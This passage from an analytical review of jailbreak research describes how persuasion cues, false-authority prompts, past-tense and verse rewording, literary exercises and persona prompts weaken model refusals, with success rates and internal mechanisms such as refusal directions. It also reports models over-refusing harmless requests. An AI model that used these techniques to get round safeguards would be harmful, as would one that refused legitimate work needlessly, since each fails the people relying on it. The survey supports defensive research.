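The group's main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), addressed most of these problems. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Every request asked how to make one of six regulated substances, and the controls were meant to match the persuasive prompts in length, tone and context. The researchers ran each combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A model classified each response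 as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two people.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
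| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

The tests of authority and unity come close to the ideal of changing only who is asking. Each test compared two prompts that described a scene, gave the model the same part in it and ended with the same question. The prompts differed by a few words. In one, the person asking was a stranger, and in the other it was a famous scientist (authority) or a member of the model's imagined family (unity).

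Penn Today, the university's news site, reported that in this experiment Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid rose from 6% to 66% when a sister asked instead of a stranger. Across all three models and six substances, the same principle raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points.

Commitment, the strongest principle, works differently from the others because it first gets the model to answer a milder question. In the example Meincke and colleagues give, the control is just the direct request. The persuasive version therefore has an extra exchange, including an answer from the model, and the two aren't matched in length or context.

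The same cues worked on models from three companies with separate safety training. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the general approach transfers between models, though the published averages don't show whether a given prompt was equally effective on each.

The experiment is narrower than its large number of conversations suggests. The researchers wrote one pair of prompts for each principle. Seven pairs and six substances make 84 prompts, and each of the three models received each prompt 500 times. The repetitions give a precise success rate for those 84 prompts, but they can't show how well another way of claiming authority would work. Meincke and colleagues found that the effect depended a lot on how they worded a principle, and they warn against treating the table as a ranking.

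They also chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This was sensible, because only a strong effect would reveal a difference between a scientist and a stranger on a request that otherwise always fails. But the models already complied with about a third of the chosen requests under the control prompts, so the results don't show whether a sister or a famous scientist would have any effect on a request that the models refuse every time, which is the usual case in jailbreak tests.

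According to *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article in the business journal Knowledge at Wharton, newer models appear harder to sway. The overall increase was 39 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. But the requests, the controls and the models all changed between the two studies, so the whole difference can't be attributed to newer training. Meincke and colleagues also mention the easier insult request as a reason for the larger effect in 2025. In some of the 2026 conversations, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the flattery or pressure.

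None of the asker's identities in the 2026 examples gave them any right to instruct the model. A famous chemist, for example, has prestige but no more control over a chatbot than any other user. The experiments therefore support the claim that models respond to social standing, but they are weaker evidence about strict role-redirection, where someone claims to be the developer or to have switched off the rules.

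### Cisco's ranking of single-message attacks

Figures from Cisco's security team come closer to this strict sense. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single-message attacks to each of 15 closed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They grouped the messages by "procedure", the kind of template each one used. "Imposter AI" had the highest success rate, at 37.50%, followed by "Soft Paraphrase" at 29.21% and "System Prompts" at 27.69%.

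Two of the top three thus seem to involve a false role. The report explains little about the labels, though it lists impersonation and system prompts as examples of procedures. "Imposter AI" could cover messages that cast the model as another AI, which would make it a persona, or messages whose author pretends to be an AI. "System Prompts" probably refers to text that imitates the application's instructions.

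Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal. They picked many of the prompts for being hard to resist, so a procedure's rank depends partly on which examples the team had collected. A procedure would also rank higher if it was used with milder requests than the others. The figures measure how well these particular prompts worked, not how often people use each kind. The models ran without the system message and content filter they would have in a product. Cisco also sells products that protect AI applications, which gives it a commercial interest in finding that models are vulnerable without added protection.

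The ranking averages results from models that behaved very differently. Across all procedures, the single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 64.91% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro. A few weak models can greatly raise a procedure's average, so 37.50% is not the chance of success against a typical model.

A separate set of attacks, which adapted over several messages, shows the same variation more clearly. Role play and persona adoption was the most successful of five strategies, with an average success rate of 29.89%, while the least successful averaged 20.04%. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, because within each strategy the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. A single setting could also matter more than the strategy. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1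 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over several messages from 88% to 43%.

### Teaching models to rank instructions

The main defence against false authority is to train models to follow the chain of command, which ranks instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of the time to a computer that gives every program full access to the machine, even a stranger's. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposes the same for models. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 project trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels. The 2026 paper extends the idea to five levels and penalises a model more for serious violations, such as letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules.

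If this training works, a customer who claims to own the bakery gains nothing, because his message still has only a user's authority. The same applies to text that a user disguises as a system message, as long as the model can tell where the text came from.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 passed more than 99% of its tests with two levels of authority, such as those in which a user tries to extract the system message. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 mini further on a new set of exercises in resolving conflicting instructions, while a program kept generating new attacks. The model's average score on 16 tests of the instruction hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests.

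The last result matters because this kind of training is easy to game. Guo and colleagues warn that a model can learn to refuse too much, which scores well on conflicting instructions but makes the model less useful. A model can also fail a hierarchy test only because it misread an instruction, so a failure doesn't always show that it ranks the sources of instructions badly.

Models that handle a few levels of authority correctly may still fail with many. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between instructions at many levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 42.7% correctly and GPT-5.4 resolved 39.4%, although the researchers estimate that at least about 80% was possible. These were the leading models of April 2026, and newer ones may do better. The test is designed for agents that combine instructions from many sources, so it is less relevant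 to a chat between one user and one model.

An openly requested persona poses a different problem because it needn't involve a dispute about authority. A customer who asks the model to play a retired baker isn't pretending to be anyone, and users are allowed to ask for characters. The request for the character and the question about the cake both come from the same user. The developer's rule against giving out the recipe outranks that user whether the customer asks outright or through the baker. The model's difficulty is recognising that the baker's answer would break the rule, and ranking sources doesn't help with that.

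The same is true of most of the Wharton prompts. The hierarchy has no rank for a sister or a famous chemist, and the scene that introduces them is ordinary user text. A model could rank every source correctly and still be more likely to comply when the request is presented as coming from a relative.

A persona in the system message is harder still for a model to handle. An attacker who uses a model through its programming interface can usually write that message, and a model trained on the instruction hierarchy should give it more weight than a user's message. The model developer's rules still come first, so the model should play the character and keep refusing. Whether it does depends on how well its refusal training works when it speaks as someone else. In the Mistral test, Llama, Gemma and Qwen mostly kept refusing when a user gave them simple personas.

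## Experiments on fiction, hypotheticals and rewording

The bakery's customer can also reword the question without changing anyone's role. The customer might ask how bakers made the ginger cake in the 1950s, put the question into rhyming couplets, or request a chapter of a novel in which somebody bakes the cake. Researchers have tried all three approaches with harmful requests.

An experiment that rewords a refused request tests refusal training only if the new version still asks for the same thing, which is hard to guarantee. For example, asking why a cake became famous is different from asking for its recipe, and a model that answers the first question while withholding the recipe is working as intended. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, gets turned down and follows with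 a smaller one. When the researchers rewrote refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the refusals went away. When the smaller request still asked for usable content, making the larger one first didn't increase compliance on any model. A drop in refusals after rewording therefore doesn't prove that a jailbreak worked.

### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, changed little more than the tense of harmful requests. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 such requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as questions about how people did these things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one reply harmful. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense.

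| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repetition accounts for only part of the increase, because a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time. The choice of judge also had a large effect. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a judge from this paper counted about twice as many successes as people did, so the lower figures seem preferable.

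Future-tense questions worked less well than past-tense ones on every model, though still better than direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about the past as less harmful. They didn't test either explanation.

The past tense almost always worked for requests about hacking and fraud, and less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers think the latter requests contain more words that make them recognizable as harmful. Another possible reason is that a question about how people did something naturally calls for a method, not a finished piece of harassment. The researchers saw something similar in o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Many of the replies that counted as successes were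 less useful than the original request required, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. Some of the measured success thus comes from changing what is requested.

Rewording also got more requests past a separate safeguard, OpenAI's input filters for the o1 models. The filters blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

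Protection against computed suffixes gave little protection against past-tense rewording. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist such suffixes, yet past-tense requests succeeded against it more often than against any other model tested. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, suffixes computed on the open-weight model Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of those to GPT-4o, while past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% and 65%.

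To see whether training could close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on requests held out of training. They also counted how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics it refused.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
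|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, as we'd expect if it exploited mismatched generalisation. But the model also began to refuse harmless requests much more often.

Other developers could have applied the same remedy since 2024. The journalist Eva Wolfangel has the impression that such questions hardly work any more, which suggests that some did. *PAST2HARM* (2026) used the method on image generators and reports successes with Google's Nano Banana Pro, including hateful letters and flowcharts about malware. Image generators have their own safeguards, so that result doesn't show how a current chat model would respond. All the models in the first table date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates there may not hold for current models.

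### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested whether verse has a similar effect. They used 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each describes a harmful topic through imagery and closes with an explicit instruction. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most reports of the study lead with this average, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers give no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell how much the verse added. Their results table also refers to the "Top 20" poems, which may mean they picked the best from a larger set.

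The second part of the study has a prose baseline. The researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one in verse under fixed instructions. They sent every prompt once in each form. The average success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse.

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
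| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the title doesn't fit the last two rows. Verse made little difference to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). The abstract's claim that verse raises success rates "up to 18 times" matches only Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. The average increase is about fivefold.

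Within a model family, smaller models were often harder to jailbreak. The 20 hand-written poems succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 nano, 5% against GPT-5 mini and 10% against GPT-5, though each of these steps is a difference of only one response. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the metaphors, in which case their low rates reflect poor comprehension more than strong safety training.

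Three open-weight models judged the responses by majority vote, and people settled the unclear cases. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. The rubric classed cooperative engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the response contained no instructions, so some vague answers may have counted as successes. Five people labelled 600 responses as a check, and the researchers report strong agreement with the judges. In one place the paper says this check covered 5% of the outputs, but 600 out of roughly 60,000 is 1%. The paper also gives a range of 45–55% for the Claude models on the hand-written poems, but its table gives 10–45%.

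In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a November 2025 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected to the withholding of the poems, which prevents others from repeating that part of the test. A reader's comment below the post relays the writer David Gerard's charge that the paper is marketing. Seven of its ten authors list an affiliation with DEXAI, a company that sells AI ethics services. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (December 2025) noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

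These problems are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 8% to 43%, because the same judges scored the poems and the prose prompts. But verse itself may not be the cause, since turning a request into a poem also makes it longer and replaces blunt words with images. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes on one model, Qwen3 14B, where verse raised the success rate from 10% to 47%. Most of them had also worked on the first study. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts and removed or added one poetic device at a time.

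Removing the rhyme turned five of the 30 poems from successes into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into harmful answers, but the cause in all seven was that the writer had replaced an obviously harmful word to make the line rhyme. Moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems also changed the outcome, while swapping in neutral terms didn't. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single device is decisive and that many small irregularities add up. Their examples also suggest that the model had learned to refuse certain words, which poets have good reasons to avoid. A prose paraphrase that avoids the same words would be a useful control.

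### Stories and literary exercises

The DeepInception jailbreak (Li and colleagues, 2023) wraps a harmful request in nested fictional scenes and tells the model to continue. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short science-fiction tales containing harmful material and asked 26 models to analyse them with a method from folklore studies. The average success rate was 71.3%, ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout.

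This result is weak evidence about the effect of fiction itself. The researchers predicted that the analysis exercise would work better than either a direct request or ordinary fiction, but they report results for neither, so the effect of the story can't be separated from that of the exercise. In several tables, they describe the 71.3% as the rate for the ten best prompts. If so, a typical tale would do worse. The tales also already contained some harmful material, so a response could count as unsafe partly for repeating it.

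The same group's next study, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), adds a baseline of direct requests and tests newer models. The researchers rewrote AILuminate prompts in five literary or scholarly forms, including a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir, and tested 31 models. Direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% for the memoir to 65% for the theological debate. Among the leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 16% of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73% and Grok 4.20 to 77%. On prompts about weapons of mass destruction, Opus 4.6 gave no harmful answers, while Mistral Large gave them 90% of the time.

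The scoring probably inflates these rates. The judge models received the response without the request and were instructed to count doubtful cases as unsafe. Direct requests scored low under the same rules, but a page of literary interpretation leaves far more room for doubt than a refusal does.

Here too, every rewritten prompt came with an exercise, such as interpreting or translating the text. Comparing models that appear in all three studies gives a rough idea of the effect of such exercises.

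| Model | Direct requests | Verse (converted) | Tales with analysis | Humanities forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 33% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 9% | 57% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 23% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 43% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 50% | 94% | 62% |

(The figures for direct requests come from the poetry study.)

The studies used different prompts and judges, so small differences between their results mean little. But Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b mostly resisted jailbreaks written in verse and did much worse once the prompt included an analytical task. This fits competing objectives better than a simple weakness to literary language, because the model can complete the legitimate analytical task only by setting out the harmful content.

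### The claim to be writing a novel

Many people picture a simpler fictional jailbreak than any of these, in which the user asks the forbidden question outright and adds that it is for a novel. Wolfangel was equally dismissive of this pretext, but the experiments above don't test her claim because each changes far more than one sentence.

Some indirect evidence supports this. The bare pretext leaves the harmful words in place, and in tests by Sorokoletova and colleagues, those words had a lot to do with whether the model refused. Impersonation and fiction also failed in most conversations from the student exercise, even against a small model.

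A short statement of purpose can still matter when the harm is mild. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to write arguments containing fallacies, such as personal attacks on an opponent, and presented the task in seven ways. Models refused far less often when the prompt presented the task as coaching. For Claude and GPT, the drop was statistically at least as large as a fall from 50% to about 5%. The argument's topic made much less difference. The framings also varied the model's role, the format of the answer and whether the prompt named a target, so the stated purpose may not explain the whole drop.

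Wolfangel's claim is therefore plausible for requests that models refuse firmly, and doubtful for milder ones they refuse only sometimes. A simple, direct test would be to send each request in three forms: alone, with the sentence about the novel, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

These jailbreaks resemble ordinary requests from people with good reasons to ask. Crime novelists write about murder, historians of the First World War study how armies used poison gas, and a teacher may want a sample of propaganda for a lesson. Developers could stop many of the jailbreaks by training models to refuse anything historical, fictional or in verse that touches on a dangerous subject, but the models would then refuse these people too.

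Models can sometimes help these people without giving an attacker anything useful. A novelist's scene can show the apprentice reading the recipe card aloud without listing the quantities. A historian of baking is harder to satisfy, because the historian may need those quantities.

Several benchmarks measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes XSTest and OKTest as sets of safe prompts that look risky. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example. PHTest and OR-Bench use automatically generated prompts of this kind, OR-Bench on a larger scale. FalseReject focuses on prompts that a model has to judge in context.

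*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. Many of these prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. Llama 3 8B, for instance, refused to create a website because it would include debatable content.

Models that refused more harmless prompts weren't noticeably safer. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was −0.03, although with 21 models a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. This is compatible with the fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where fewer jailbreaks came with more over-refusal. Developers differ in how well they teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so one model can do better than another on both counts, but a developer who simply adds refusals to a given model still faces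 a trade-off.

The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo give a rough estimate of that trade-off. Suppose 1,000 people ask about sensitive subjects, and ten of them want to do harm and each try 20 past-tense versions of their question. Before fine-tuning, about seven of the ten succeed, and the model refuses about 30 of the 990 innocent people. With 5% refusals in the training mix, none of the ten succeeds, but the model refuses about 218 innocent people. Most of us would accept that trade-off for a question about bioweapons, but probably not for one about picking locks.

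Better training can reduce the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering everyday ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared methods by counting refusals of harmful StrongREJECT requests and of 500 everyday requests. R2D, an earlier method, blocked most of the harmful requests but often caused many more refusals of everyday ones. The new method, which has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason, kept most of the protection and caused fewer false refusals, though these remained common in some settings.

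The over-refusal benchmarks test each prompt separately, so they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but not whether a slightly different wording would have led the model to comply. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* therefore tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent.

### Which findings have independent support

Several groups, using different requests, models and judges, have found evidence that changing a request's form can weaken refusals. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, researchers used a method that depended less on a writer's skill. They paraphrased requests by using Google Translate to translate them into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They separately checked that each version kept its original intent.

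Evidence about particular forms is narrower. The past-tense rates for chat models come from one study, though its code and prompts are public and the effect appeared in all ten models. The verse results come from one group, which withheld its hand-written poems, and most of the attempt to explain the results concerns a single 14-billion-parameter model. The same group also ran both experiments with literary exercises. These studies provide no reliable rate for fiction alone, without an exercise or a new character for the model to play.

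## What happens inside the model

The experiments described so far change a prompt and examine the reply. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also measure the computation that produces the reply. These measurements can help distinguish between explanations, because competing objectives, gaps in refusal training and a change of character can all lead to the same harmful reply.

### Activations and directions

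A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand, for every token.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, so we could plot it as a point on graph paper. We send the bakery's model many forbidden requests and many ordinary ones, and record the activation at the end of each message. The activations average (6, 3) for the forbidden requests and (2, 0) for the ordinary ones. The arrow from the ordinary average to the forbidden one, (4, 3), is a direction in activation space. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives an arrow of length 1, $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The position of any activation $h$ along the direction is then $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$.

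| Message (invented numbers) | Activation | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average forbidden request | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Average ordinary request | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| Recipe request inside a persona prompt | (3, 1) | 3.0 |

Here the persona has moved the recipe request most of the way towards the ordinary ones.

The evidence a direction provides depends on how researchers use it. If positions along it correlate with the rate of harmful answers, something else about the prompts may cause both. A probe is a small classifier that predicts an outcome from the activations. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the outcome, but the model may not use that information. An intervention changes the activations while the model runs. If the answers also change, the activations must affect them, although a real prompt might produce the same answers through a different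 mechanism.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did the same calculation on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

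Here $a$ is the activation at a particular layer and at one of the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate direction. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that most strongly controlled refusals in a validation test while changing little else.

When they removed the direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed in most models. In the invented example, removing the direction puts both averages on the same point, so they no longer separate forbidden requests from ordinary ones. When they added the direction, the model refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Both interventions require access to the model's weights, so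 they aren't natural-language jailbreaks, but they show that refusal can depend on a very small part of a model's computation.

The word "single" in the title is too strong in at least one respect. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system message, but to 22.6% when it had its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Something other than this direction was evidently preventing harmful answers. The system message made little difference in Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

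*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later sorted refusals into 11 categories and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a vague question or a missing ability. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, apparently because the categories share a core.

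*Minionese* (2026) summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. If so, teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm wouldn't be enough to stop every persona prompt.

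### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for a common mechanism behind different jailbreaks in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They started with 25 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues, and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between the model's activations on a request with and without the jailbreak. If a persona and a story change the activations in similar ways, their vectors should point in similar directions.

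The jailbreak vectors pointed in similar directions to some extent. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. That is a lot of overlap, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0.

In a stronger test, the researchers took prompts that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's activations while it wrote its reply. The table shows the share of these prompts that still succeeded, averaged over all the types tested. Without this intervention, every figure would be 100%.

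| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (persona) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Evil Confidant (persona) | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Developer mode (role-redirection) | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0% | not tested |
| Mixed writing tasks, including poems | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Computed suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Random direction | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

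A vector from a persona prompt could stop jailbreaks that used a computed suffix, and vice versa. A random direction also stopped some jailbreaks, occasionally by garbling the answer so that it no longer addressed the question. Adding the vectors to harmful requests produced jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. They built a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks shifted the activations away from the harmful end, but the size of the shift didn't match the success rate. Poems and other distracting writing tasks caused some of the largest shifts but weren't the most effective jailbreaks. On Qwen1.5 14B, the Evil Confidant persona succeeded on 97% of requests with a fairly small shift. It seems to have worked even though the model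 still represented the request as harmful, which fits competing objectives better than a simple failure to recognise harm.

The harmfulness measurement is also ambiguous. Ball and colleagues took it at the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction, so it may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole instruction instead, the drops were smaller in three of the four models. They describe this part of their study as correlational.

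### Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion about shared mechanisms. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes took only the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the jailbreak would succeed. Successes and failures were equally common in the data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

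When the training data included every type of jailbreak, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then trained probes on the ten most successful types, leaving out one at a time. On the type left out, average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as having no explicit safety training.

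The drop may occur because a probe can do well on familiar jailbreak types without detecting what makes them work. If the AIM persona nearly always succeeds on a model, the probe only has to recognise AIM. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the probes must also have picked up something that affects the model's behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues used them to push activations towards what a probe associated with success, the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, and pushing the other way reduced it.

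The two studies are hard to reconcile. If subtracting one vector stops nearly every type of jailbreak, we'd expect the types to share something that a probe trained on nine of them could detect in the tenth.

The disagreement may arise because the two experiments tested different things. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had worked and pushed the model's activations back towards refusal, which might stop a jailbreak however it had got past refusal. Kirch and colleagues had to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. That depends on how it gets past refusal, so studying one kind of jailbreak may not help predict whether another will work.

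The studies also used different models, and neither paper rules out the other's conclusion. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect. Their results suggest that detectors trained on known jailbreaks may miss a new type, even if it suppresses refusal in the same way.

A probe built by Park and colleagues also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. They used it to examine why an ordinary personality description in the system message can change a jailbreak's success rate. On Llama 2 13B under one automated attack, they found an axis that separated successes from failures. Each personality's average position on this axis had a 0.94 correlation with its success rate. That covers only six conditions, and a probe that predicts individual outcomes well will usually get the averages right too, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. For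 job descriptions that the probe hadn't seen, such as a philosophy tutor, the correlation fell to 0.61. Park and colleagues don't claim that the axis causes the differences in success rate.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

None of these directions measures which character the model is playing. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, come closer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a personality trait and computes the vector as the difference in average activations between two contrasting groups of responses. Developers can then monitor the trait during a conversation, or suppress it by subtracting the vector, without retraining the model. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait.

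But a persona prompt can change many traits at once, so Lu and colleagues looked for a more general measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, with five versions of the instruction to play it. Another model checked whether the answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations to get one vector per role.

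They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters to professional, assistant-like ones. The default assistant, which the researchers hadn't used to find this direction, was almost at the professional end. They defined the assistant axis more simply, as the model's average activation in its default character minus the average over the roles it fully played. The two methods gave similar directions.

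The axis also appears to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models' descriptions of themselves shifted towards helpful human jobs such as therapist and consultant. This supports the idea that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already produce.

Steering models along the axis changed how they played roles. When asked to be an economist, Qwen3 32B still introduced itself as a language model from Alibaba. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further made models write in a mystical or theatrical style.

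They tested jailbreaks with 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question from Shah and colleagues' data. With the personas, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced the harmful answers. The steered models mostly answered a harmless version of the question, for example by suggesting a boycott instead of vandalism, and didn't refuse much more often.

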